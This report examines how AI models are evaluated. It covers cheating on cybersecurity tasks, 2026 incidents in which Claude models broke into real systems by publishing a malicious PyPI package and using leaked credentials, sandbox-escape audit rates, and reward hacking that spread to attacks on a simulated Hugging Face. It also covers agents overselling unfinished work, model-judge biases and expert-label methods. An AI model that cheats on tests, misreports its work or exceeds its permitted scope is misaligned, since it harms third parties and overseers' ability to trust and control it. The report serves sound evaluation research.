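Stating the rules more explicitly reduces cheating but doesn't end it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With no rule against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved 26.1% honestly. Some searched the internet for published solutions or read files that contained the answers.

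The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, lowered the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more when told not to, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test's own infrastructure. Cheating caused only by unclear rules should have stopped once the rules were clear, so the drop roughly indicates how much of the original cheating had that cause. The warning of automatic failure could also explain part of the drop.

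The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in every model it tested. Its Frontier AI Trends Report counts a run as cheating when the model leaves the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute used a model to monitor for violations, and it treats its rates as minimum estimates because the monitor could miss some. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026), models that had cheated admitted it and called it wrong less than half the time when asked. Testers who relied on models' own accounts would therefore miss many violations, even of explicit rules.

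### When the facts are unclear

In four incidents in 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their cybersecurity skills. Anthropic analysed the incidents in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model attacks a practice target to find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

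In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, to reach its target. It needed an email address to register, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, then found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software, installed the package. One of these systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a company's live database.

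Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. To test whether it could have identified the systems as real, Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems, whereas the model had clearly identified only about 1% as signs of the real internet during the incident.

The researchers also replayed the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. When they added stronger signs that the target was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. An explicit statement that the computer was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22%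 of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when given immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when given three turns earlier.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake when it found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. In replays, it acted against the company's system 69% of the time. The rate fell to 23% when there was a banner prohibiting access, and to zero when an operator said that access was not permitted. When asked who had authorised the attack, it answered every time that it had no permission.

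Anthropic identifies two faults: biased reading of the evidence and recklessness in pursuing a task. Neither would have shown up clearly in a test that told the models which systems were real and which were off limits. The rule against attacking strangers' computers isn't controversial, and the models mostly followed it once someone spelled out the facts, but they made mistakes in deciding whether it applied.

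This supports the argument for testing unclear situations, but the incidents also left unusually clear evidence. The company scanned roughly 481 million records for signs of internet access and found no other cases as serious. A scan like this would miss a model that was equally biased in summarising research, because that bias would not involve a break-in.

The evidence has limits. The four incidents covered seven runs, all in exercises built by the same outside partner, and the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products. The company was also investigating its own models, though it has given METR access for an independent investigation. In July it had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models' outputs described their environment as a simulation. It has since concluded that it relied too heavily on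 those outputs.

### When principles conflict

Some questions remain open even when everyone knows the facts. Developers publish specifications of the principles a model should follow, and these principles can conflict. For example, a company might ask a model for help charging different prices in rich and poor regions, which could set the company's profits against fairness to its customers.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values. They gave the requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored how strongly each response favoured each value. The models differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

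The method needs no answer key, because it measures disagreement instead of correctness. It can't show which model chose well, and models that agree may share a mistake. Disagreement helped locate faults in the specifications. Where it was high, OpenAI's models were several times as likely to all violate their own specification, which suggests that the text was contradictory or vague on those points. But the judges of compliance were also models, and they agreed with each other only moderately. The requests were also artificial, so the 70,000 cases don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

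### Overselling hard-to-check work

Greenblatt's main complaint is that models make their work look better than it is. They play down problems, and they stop early while claiming to have finished. He saw this most on large or difficult tasks that a program couldn't easily check.

In one case, several agents had tried different approaches to improving a score, and one got much better results by blatantly cheating. Greenblatt asked a model to merge the approaches and describe how they differed. The model did not flag the cheating, and he wasted time on the merged version. When he asked about it, the model immediately confirmed that the approach cheated. In another case, a script for setting up new computers produced errors, but the model reported the task was done.

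Lack of skill doesn't explain these two cases well, because both models had the information and left it out. The data-science agents that noticed an ambiguous request and didn't tell the user had a similar fault. Other examples are harder to interpret, such as when a model replaces a difficult requirement with an easier one, because it may have misunderstood the task. Greenblatt concedes that he often can't tell poor alignment from poor ability.

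He also says his evidence is mostly personal experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which are no longer the newest models. He often runs agents for long periods without supervision on unusually hard tasks, and he expects people who work closely with a model on typical programming to see fewer problems. An AI company employee who commented on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* objected to its mood but did not dispute any particular claim.

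In April, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, measured against what models could do by then. He thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is little easier than doing the work. Companies have commercial reasons to fix faults that customers notice, so he expects the easily measured ones to improve first. If he is right, visible cheating could become less common while overselling hardly changes.

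Collections of reported incidents can't show how common overselling is. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public complaints about agents, which a model sorted into overlapping categories. Overeagerness accounts for 43.4% of them, sycophancy for 9.1% and reward hacking for 6.0%. Nobody has verified the complaints and, more importantly, people report what they notice. A deleted database is much easier to notice than a flattering assessment or a weak analysis with a confident summary. Incident reports are therefore subject to selection bias, as benchmarks are.

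METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* examines a smaller set more closely. In 25 incidents, the agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. That is reassuring about these incidents, but METR could include only incidents that someone had found.

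### How an automated audit works

Testers can look for misconduct in open-ended situations by having one model investigate another. Anthropic released a tool for this, called Petri, in October 2025, and uses a more elaborate internal version before it releases a model. An audit with Petri proceeds as follows:

1. A person writes a short description of what to investigate, such as whether a model will break out of its test environment when the task can't be done otherwise.
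2. An auditor model invents a setting, writes the target model's instructions and plays the part of the user.
3. When the target runs a command or opens a file, the auditor makes up a plausible result. It can also go back to an earlier point and try something else.
4. A judge model reads the record of the conversation and scores it for particular kinds of behaviour, such as deception.

Because the auditor responds to what the target does, an audit can reach situations that a fixed list of questions would miss. Audits can also reveal odd judgment. When Anthropic released Petri, it said that some models tried to report a company even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. The models seemed to react more to the style of the story than to any harm in it.

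After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic used its internal version to create similar conditions. One scenario was a capture-the-flag exercise that the model could solve only by going outside its permitted scope. Others were coding tasks it couldn't finish without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

| Model | Severe harm in the capture-the-flag exercise | Tried to escape the sandbox |
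|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

If clear violations reveal a model's general character, the models should rank in roughly the same order in both columns. The rank correlation between the two is exactly zero. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape the sandbox but did severe harm in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. With only eight models, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.7, and Mythos 5 did badly in both scenarios. Still, a low rate in one test was a poor guide to the rate in the other, although both concerned crossing boundaries.

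#### What the scores rest on

The percentages do not estimate how often the models would do harm in ordinary use, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often real users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits. Anthropic also warns that the results, including the exact ranking of the models, depend on details of how the auditor works. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate from a model grader.

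A model grader rated behaviour for biased reasoning in 12 scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, slightly better than Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which averaged about 4.5 to 4.7. Yet the company was more worried about Mythos 5's behaviour. Mythos 5 may have been biased less often but with worse consequences, which an average would not show.

An audit also covers only the situations that someone thinks to describe. The audits before Mythos 5's release gave no warning of misconduct this serious, partly because nobody had tried a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no permitted way to solve it. The company now tests for this but expects that other gaps remain, because a model might misbehave in a vast range of conditions.

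### Evaluation awareness

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Willison (2023) posted an early warning that more capable models would be better at recognising the circumstances of their training, and so more likely to learn to act as expected only in those circumstances.

Models can more easily recognize a test when the task is tidy. Tests usually have a single goal and few irrelevant details, whereas real work involves old emails, half-finished files and people who change their minds. Features that make a violation easy to score, such as an answer file left in the open, can also look suspicious. Automated audits can be messier, but Anthropic acknowledges that an auditor model's messages may read as though a model wrote them.

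In the replications of the cybersecurity incidents, models did severe harm only in runs where they had said that at least part of the situation was fake. This suggests that models behave worse when they suspect a test, whereas the usual worry is that they behave better and so look safer than they are. In 76% of the runs where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that whoever it encountered there was a bot or an actor.

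The size of the error depends on how often the model suspects a test and how much the suspicion changes its behaviour. Let s be the share of runs in which it thinks the situation is fake, f its rate of harm in those runs and r its rate in the others. Then

rate of harm = s × f + (1 − s) × r

If f and r are the same in tests and in real use, the error in the test result is

test rate − real rate = (s in tests − s in real use) × (f − r)

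Evaluation awareness can bias a score in either direction. Suppose a model classifies 60% of test runs and 2% of real tasks as likely tests. If it does harm in half of the cases it classifies this way and in no others, its harm rate is 30% in testing and 1% in real tasks. If it instead does no harm in those cases and does harm in 10% of the others, the rates are 4% and 9.8%.

The formula treats suspicion as a cause of harm, but a model may also conclude that a situation is fake because that conclusion lets it continue. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 record at different points and questioned the model. Shortly after the model had committed to the malicious package, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged possible real-world effects. By action 250, the figure had fallen to about 15%, even though evidence that the model was on the real internet had kept growing. If the plan encouraged the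 belief that the situation was fake, s could be high in the real situations where harm is most likely.

Training may contribute to this because many training environments are simulations, so a model that learns to assume it is in one will usually be right. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes used this assumption to excuse reckless or dishonest acts during training. In one case, it justified using a colleague's credit card on the grounds that it was in a sandbox. Such episodes made up about 0.025% of its training and were concentrated in computer-use tasks that often had no working solution.

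### Whether reward hacking spreads

Training with a faulty grader can reward cheating, which might spread to behaviour that no grader rewarded. Anthropic tested this with a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking. The test simulated, in simplified form, a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity benchmark and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

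In the simulation, the model could reach the answer only by stealing administrator credentials, uploading a malicious dataset to a simulated Hugging Face and reading private data there. The copy of Opus 4.8 trained to reward-hack attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, with a margin of error from about 26% to 52%. Eight released models, including ordinary Opus 4.8, never did, so the extra training is the most likely cause.

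This is good evidence that a habit of cheating can spread to more serious violations. However, the attack was still a way of cheating on a test, and notes from other simulated agents explained how to carry it out. The experiment doesn't show whether such training also makes a model flatter its users or give careless advice. The developers had also sought out reward hacking, which they normally try to remove.

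Evidence from ordinary training is more mixed. Anthropic had a model look for training episodes in which Claude recognised a rule but argued its way around it. The most common argument was that the tests wouldn't check for compliance. If the graders had consistently rewarded such reasoning, it should have become more frequent, but in Mythos 5 it fell from 3.4% of episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training, and in three of the other four models it stayed roughly flat. The count includes only written reasoning, so it could miss a habit that the models stopped mentioning. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some models try to escape their sandboxes more than others, but has not confirmed this.

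Good habits learned on one kind of task may also carry over to others. Some training tasks are deliberately impossible and reward a model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. A partly trained version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 averaged 5.2 for biased reasoning on the ten-point scale. After further training, the released model averaged 4.1, while a copy trained on more of these alignment tasks averaged 2.8. Rewarding behaviour that is fairly easy to check thus seems to have improved how the model handled less clear situations, though the audit scenarios also involved tasks with unwelcome limits.

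The developers trained the released version of Mythos 5 without an early set of these tasks. They had worried that the tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. Alignment tests at the time showed only a small difference between the two versions, within the variation between earlier training runs. The company now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

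## Scoring open-ended work with human and model judges

Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5 relied on a model that rated behaviour from 1 to 10, because no program can measure how biased a piece of reasoning is. For the same reason, a person or a model has to score most open-ended work, and the score depends on both the tester's instructions and the judge's ability.

### Absolute ratings

A judge's simplest task is to give an absolute rating, a number on a fixed scale. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), GPT-4o scored each response to a dilemma from 1 to 5 for how well its reasoning supported its recommendation. The judge followed step-by-step instructions and considered whether the response dealt with the main trade-offs. The researchers told it not to reward or penalise a response for the side it took.

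On such a scale, advice to start a project and advice to drop it could both earn a 5. A well-argued recommendation based on a false belief about the budget could also earn a 5, unless the judge checked the facts.

Absolute ratings are hard to compare because some judges are generous and others avoid the ends of the scale. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an expert rates every argument 0 or 1 and a model picks the right rating 80% of the time. If the model also answers 0 or 1, its mean squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.17 or 0.83 instead, the error falls to 0.16, although its judgment is no better. Only a few leading models in the study had a lower mean squared error than they would have had by giving every argument the average rating.

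### Pairwise comparison

A judge who compares two pieces of work and picks the better one doesn't need a scale. The professionals in GDPval worked this way. To turn many such verdicts into a ranking, testers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength s:

chance that A beats B = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Suppose judges prefer model A to model B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B to model C in 75 of 100. If C's strength is set to 1, then B's is 3 and A's is 4.5. The formula predicts that A will beat C in 4.5/5.5, or 82%, of comparisons, even if nobody has compared them. The Elo formula for chess has the same form, and A's lead over B corresponds to about 70 Elo points.

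If judges preferred C to A, the prediction would be wrong, and no set of single-number strengths could fit all three results. This could happen if A and B differed mainly in accuracy while A and C differed mainly in style, so that the judges applied different standards to the two pairs.

The strengths are also only relative, since multiplying them all by ten changes none of the predictions. So the top model might still give bad advice. Testers can add work by human experts to the comparisons, as GDPval did, to measure the models against a known standard.

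### Rubrics

A rubric divides the judgment into smaller questions. DeepResearch Bench II, which tests systems that write long research reports, uses one. According to Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, its builders automatically extracted facts and inferences from survey articles by experts, cleaned the list by hand and had specialists revise it. A system then has to write a report on the same subject as one of the articles. Some of the original articles are off limits, so the system must find the material elsewhere. A grader can check whether the report contains each listed fact and inference.

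The rubric thus replaces the question "Is this a good report?" with a long series of questions that have fairly clear answers. Graders have less to argue about, and developers can see exactly what a report missed. But this is criterion narrowing again, because the rubric contains only what the experts' article contained. A report earns no credit for a sound inference that the experts overlooked, or for showing that the question was badly framed. Jing accepts that the benchmark measures something real and objects only to treating a good score as proof of general research ability.

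Jing imagines a historical report in which every citation is genuine and supports the sentence it follows. The report takes its central claim about what caused an event from another historian, without considering contrary evidence in the primary sources. The report could pass checks on facts, citations and structure. A rubric could include a criterion about contrary evidence, but only if its author foresaw the fault. Jing's argument is conceptual, so it does not show how often real reports have this fault.

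Rubrics work well alongside automated graders. *SQBench* (Sun, 2026) has 220 tasks involving office work, research, software and business. A program checks whatever it can, such as file formats and calculations, and a model judge uses rubrics for the rest. The judge scored at least part of 107 tasks. The benchmark also has a separate list of faults, such as invented facts and unauthorised actions. Of 2,348 results that met all the functional requirements, 4.8% failed because of one of these faults, which a count of satisfied requirements would have missed. However, the list includes only faults that someone anticipated.

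The problem is worse when developers use rubrics as training rewards. Asking judges for a holistic rating as well lets them mark down poor work that meets every criterion.

### Faults that researchers have measured in model judges

Model judges tend to prefer long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) compared a version of GPT-4 with its own normal answers, so it should have won 50% of the time. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when the researchers asked it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked it to be verbose. They then estimated statistically how much length influenced the judge, and calculated what the win rates would have been for answers of equal length. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

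The judge's preference for longer answers may have been partly justified, because a longer answer can include useful detail. Correcting for length removes credit for that detail along with the bias.

The order of the answers also affects a model judge's verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 pairs of similar answers and then swapped their order. Its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. A tester can run every comparison in both orders and count a win only when the verdicts agree, which doubles the number of judgments. Similar answers exaggerate the problem. On ordinary pairs, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with human judges 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

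A judge's preference for its own work is harder to establish. GPT-4's answers won about 10 percentage points more often when GPT-4 judged them than when people did, but Zheng and colleagues thought their data too limited to show a bias. Two of the newer judges tried for *PRISMM-Bench* also favoured their own answers. A model could favour its own answers because it recognises the style, or because it judges them using the same false information it used to write them, in which case it will miss the mistakes.

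Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, chance alone would produce a match a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors.

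This weakens a popular remedy, taking the majority verdict of several judges. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and their perfect agreement makes the result look more trustworthy than it is.

The judge models in these studies are one to three years old, so the exact figures may no longer hold. Newer models probably make fewer careless mistakes as judges, but their remaining mistakes may not be more varied.

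### Judging arguments when nobody knows the conclusion

Testers can measure a judge's accuracy only if they have better judgments to compare it with. Even experts disagree on many questions that matter for AI safety. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and their colleagues at Redwood Research study what they call conceptual questions, which nobody can settle by looking up the answer or applying an accepted method. Examples include whether a moral theory is right and whether an AI system is conscious.

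People who disagree about such a question can still agree about the quality of an argument. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall, but only for a world with a finite number of people. Bob objects that the theory fails when there are infinitely many. Utilitarians and their opponents can both see that Bob's objection is irrelevant to what Alice said.

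The team's dataset is called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). According to Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, it contains 560 short texts that defend a position, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings of those arguments. The topics include philosophy, decision theory and risks from advanced AI. Experts rate each argument from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

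| Scale | What the expert considers |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How important the point under attack is to the position |
| Strength | How successful the attack on that point is |
| Correctness | How much of what the argument claims is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can tell what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it has nothing to do with criticising the position |
| Single issue | Whether it concentrates on one point |
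| Overall | How good it is as a whole |

One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. Its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

A critic replies that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this reply overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, which is a fact about her. Another critic replies that the second premise contains the hidden moral claim, because saying that all her beliefs are true endorses her beliefs about what people ought to do. The experts gave this reply 0.95, 1 and 1. They could rate both replies without deciding whether anyone could ever derive a moral conclusion from facts.

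Claude Opus 4 gave the first reply a score of 0.9. It noted that the premise describes a belief, but then called the reply a devastating critique. This was one of the model's largest errors, and Cooper and colleagues consider it a typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong verdict after little reasoning.

#### How well models do

According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings. The correlation doesn't change if a model is uniformly generous or keeps its ratings close to the middle, so a model can't raise its score by hedging.

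The choice of measure affects how models compare. The first version of the dataset, from September 2025, came with two other measures. One counted how often a model put two arguments in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs that the expert rated very differently. The other averaged the model's errors on the individual scales. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did no better than chance at ordering arguments and Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better, but their average errors were about equal.

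LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The other 40% comes from a test of whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent and a set of multiple-choice questions on decision theory. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, at 73.6 out of 100. The other tests could have contributed at most 40 points, so its LMCA score was at least 56. Cooper and colleagues put the highest attainable LMCA score at about 85 and report that the best models were still well below it. Index scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected LMCA to start becoming less able to distinguish the best models in about a year.

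Progress on this kind of judgment has therefore been steady, but it may not come from the training that made models good at mathematics. In the 2025 experiments, letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1 ordered arguments slightly better and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse, both well within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues suspect that models learn extended reasoning mainly on problems with checkable answers, and that it transfers poorly to philosophy. The results fit that explanation but can't confirm it, because the experiments varied how long the models reasoned, not how developers had trained them.

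#### The comparison with people

The 2025 version also shows how human experts compare with GPT-5, the best model at the time. Cooper had rated nearly every argument, so the researchers measured how far other people's ratings, and GPT-5's, were from Cooper's first ratings of the same arguments. Zero would be a perfect match:

| Second expert | Arguments rated by both experts | Expert's average error | GPT-5's average error |
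|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The experts' errors were 22% to 33% smaller than GPT-5's. The model's prompt was simple and contained no examples, and giving models examples helped them avoid some mistakes. The experts also had the advantage of working together, so some of their agreement may reflect shared views.

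GPT-5 is now more than a year old. In September, METR (2026) included LMCA among its five capability tests of Claude Opus 5.5. In November, METR found that models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which may be based on the same dataset.

### What expert disagreement does to the highest score

A perfect judge would score about 85 on LMCA rather than 100, because the experts' ratings contain errors. Suppose each rating is the argument's true quality plus random noise. A perfect judge's correlation with the ratings then equals the square root of the share of the ratings' variance that comes from quality. A correlation of 0.85 implies that this share is 0.85², or about 72%, and the other 28% is noise.

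A second expert with equally large, independent errors would have a correlation of only 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, with the first. On these assumptions, a model that scores 72 is as good as a second expert, and a model that scores 80 is better. A score above 85 would be a warning sign, because the model would have to predict part of the noise, perhaps by learning a particular rater's habits.

To see where the disagreement came from, Cooper and colleagues had four people rate the same 52 arguments independently, and two more rate some of them. The raters then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours. They could change a rating if someone pointed out something they had missed, but not merely because others disagreed.

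Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, the raters largely agreed about how strong an argument was even though they held opposite views about its conclusion, as the method requires. Three large disagreements remained, over what a text meant, how convincing an imaginary example was, and whether the position's author had already accounted for the objection.

Much of the noise in the ratings came from haste. Cooper's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123, but the difference fell to 0.077 after Cooper double-checked them, before seeing anyone else's ratings. GPT-5's ratings differed from the same average by 0.169. Having experts double-check their own ratings can therefore raise a benchmark's ceiling considerably, without hiring anyone else.

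Raters can't resolve other disagreements by taking more care, because the question leaves something open. The argument in one text is that choosing a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The reply is that selecting the embryo harms nobody, since the child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find this convincing at first, but philosophers know strong objections to the principle behind it. A rater who assumes that the reader knows those objections will score the reply lower than one who doesn't. Adding context to the text would settle which rating is right, but it would also remove some of the ambiguity.

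### Objections to LMCA

LMCA depends heavily on one person, Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. There are only 679 more ratings than arguments, so at least 782 arguments (54%) have a single rating. A high score on those means agreement with Cooper, who may be an excellent judge, rather than with a consensus of philosophers. The other raters mostly work in the same field and have discussed the rubric together, so a wider group would probably disagree more.

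Cooper and colleagues warn that a model judge could also score well by noticing patterns in authorship, length and style, without following the reasoning. In the first version, models had written about half of the rated arguments, and these were disproportionately weak. Long arguments by the researchers were almost always strong and had a recognisable style. The raters didn't see who had written an argument, but they could often guess.

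The researchers deliberately added some model-written arguments that their best model judges disagreed on, and others that those judges had rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly. This made the test harder for the judges of the time. Like other difficulty filters, it may also make later progress look faster than it was.

Outsiders can check little of this. Researchers have to request the data, which helps keep it out of training sets. A separate team tested its own models on 763 of the arguments in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026). It had to write its own rating instructions because the originals were not public, so its error figures can't be compared with the published ones.

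Even a perfect judge of arguments may not be good at coming up with them. LMCA's contribution to the index covers only judging, although the researchers can also ask one model for a new argument and have another rate it. Drucker and Mahowald tested something closer to a philosopher's work by having one copy of a model look for counterexamples to the definition of a concept and another copy fix the definition, over repeated rounds. Across 20 concepts, experts judged many of the counterexamples invalid.

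These objections limit what a score means, but they don't make the dataset arbitrary. Experts agreed with each other more closely than GPT-5 agreed with any of them, even on questions with no answer key. To score advice about whether to start a project, experienced managers could similarly rate the arguments for and against starting, long before anyone knew how the project turned out.

### Correcting a cheap judge with a few expert labels

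Experts are too expensive to rate everything, and model judges are cheap but biased. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name, combines the two. The judge scores every item, experts score a random sample, and the sample shows how far off the judge is on average:

corrected score = judge's mean on all items + (experts' mean on the sample − judge's mean on the sample)

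Suppose a judge gives 5,000 pieces of a model's work an average score of 0.74. Experts give 200 of those pieces an average of 0.61, while the judge gave the same 200 an average of 0.72. The judge overrated those 200 by an average of 0.11, so the corrected score is 0.74 − 0.11 = 0.63.

The experts' average alone would also have been a fair estimate. The judge adds precision because its ratings suggest that the 200 items were slightly worse than the whole set. If the experts' scores and the judge's scores each have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.2, the corrected score has a standard error of about 0.015, compared with 0.021 for the experts' average. Without the judge, the tester would need more than 400 expert labels to reach 0.015.

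A judge that agrees poorly with the experts can make the estimate worse. A later version of the method therefore gives the judge's information a weight, which falls to zero if the judge is useless. With the best weight and unlimited free ratings from the judge, the number of expert labels needed is multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts':

| Correlation | Labels needed, compared with using experts alone |
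|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% |
| 0.70 | 51% |
| 0.85 | 28% |
| 0.95 | 10% |

A model judge with a correlation of 0.70 reduces the number of human labels needed by only half. A judge's correlation on a dataset like LMCA, which mixes excellent arguments with terrible ones, probably overstates how useful the judge would be for scoring one strong model, because that model's outputs would be closer in quality and harder to tell apart.

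The correction also has to be estimated separately for each model. If a judge overrates models from its own family by 0.15 and others by 0.05, applying one correction to all of them would leave the ranking biased. At 200 labels per model, comparing ten models takes 2,000 labels. The labeled sample must also be random. If experts rate only the work they find easy to assess, the correction works only if the judge's error is the same on everything else, and the evaluation again relies on a selected set of tasks.

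### Why a judge no better than the model saves so little

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if a model judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of removing the judge's bias can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge grades all 100 answers and is right about 90 of them. The judge is most useful if all ten of its mistakes are correct answers that it rejects. It then accepts 80 answers, all of them correct, and rejects 20, half of them correct, so only the rejected answers remain uncertain.

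Without the judge, the variance of the scores is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, the remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. The tester therefore still needs 0.05/0.09, or 56%, of the expert labels needed without the judge. If the model and the judge both have accuracy a, the smallest possible share is 1/(2a), which can't fall below one half.

Other patterns of error save fewer labels. If the judge rejects five correct answers and accepts five wrong ones, it saves about 20% of the labels. If all ten mistakes are wrong answers that it accepts, it has accepted every answer and saves no labels. Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in practice were smaller than the theoretical limit.

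The same judge would be far more helpful with a weak model. If a model is right half the time, a judge whose verdicts are 90% accurate, with its mistakes divided equally, saves 64% of the labels. But testers most need help with new models, which may be better than any available judge. A company that has just trained its strongest model can only judge it with a weaker model or with the model itself.

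The limit doesn't apply if the judge is more accurate than the model, and a judge can be more accurate without being more capable. Checking may be easier than solving, as it is for sudoku, or the judge may have a reference answer that the model didn't see. On open-ended work, checking is often about as hard as doing the work. Experts also have to write the reference answer or the rubric, so preparing the judge takes some of the labour saved on labels.

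An expert takes 5 to 15 minutes to give a short text an LMCA rating. At that speed, 1,000 pass-or-fail verdicts would take between 83 and 250 hours. If the judge were no better than the model being evaluated, people would still have to do at least half of that work.

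## Estimating quality without an answer key

Sometimes experts can't provide even a few reliable labels, because nobody knows the right answer yet or because the model is better at the task than they are. Testers can still learn something from whether the model's answers contradict each other, whether judges agree, how well people make decisions with the model's help, and what happens later.

| Method | What the tester collects | What the tester gets | Main weakness |
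|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | One model's answers to related questions | Proof that some answers are wrong | A model can be consistently wrong |
| Agreement between judges | Several judges' verdicts on the same work | An estimate of each judge's accuracy | Judges can share mistakes |
| Peer prediction | Several models' answers to the same question | A ranking of the answers | Models can share false beliefs or deceive together |
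| Debate | Arguments for and against an answer | A judge's verdict | The judge may be unable to check the arguments |
| Sandwiching | Work by non-experts who have a model's help | The gap between their results and experts' | Some expert must be able to do the task |
| Delayed outcomes | Predictions now and results later | Measured accuracy | Results come late and are partly luck |

### Consistency checks

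Suppose a model gives a project a 0.7 chance of making a profit and, in a separate conversation, a 0.5 chance of not making one. We can tell that at least one estimate is wrong without knowing how the project will turn out, because the two chances should add up to 1. A bettor could exploit this by selling the model two tickets at prices that match its estimates. One costs $0.70 and pays $1 if the project makes a profit, and the other costs $0.50 and pays $1 if it doesn't. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out $1, so the model loses $0.20 whatever happens.

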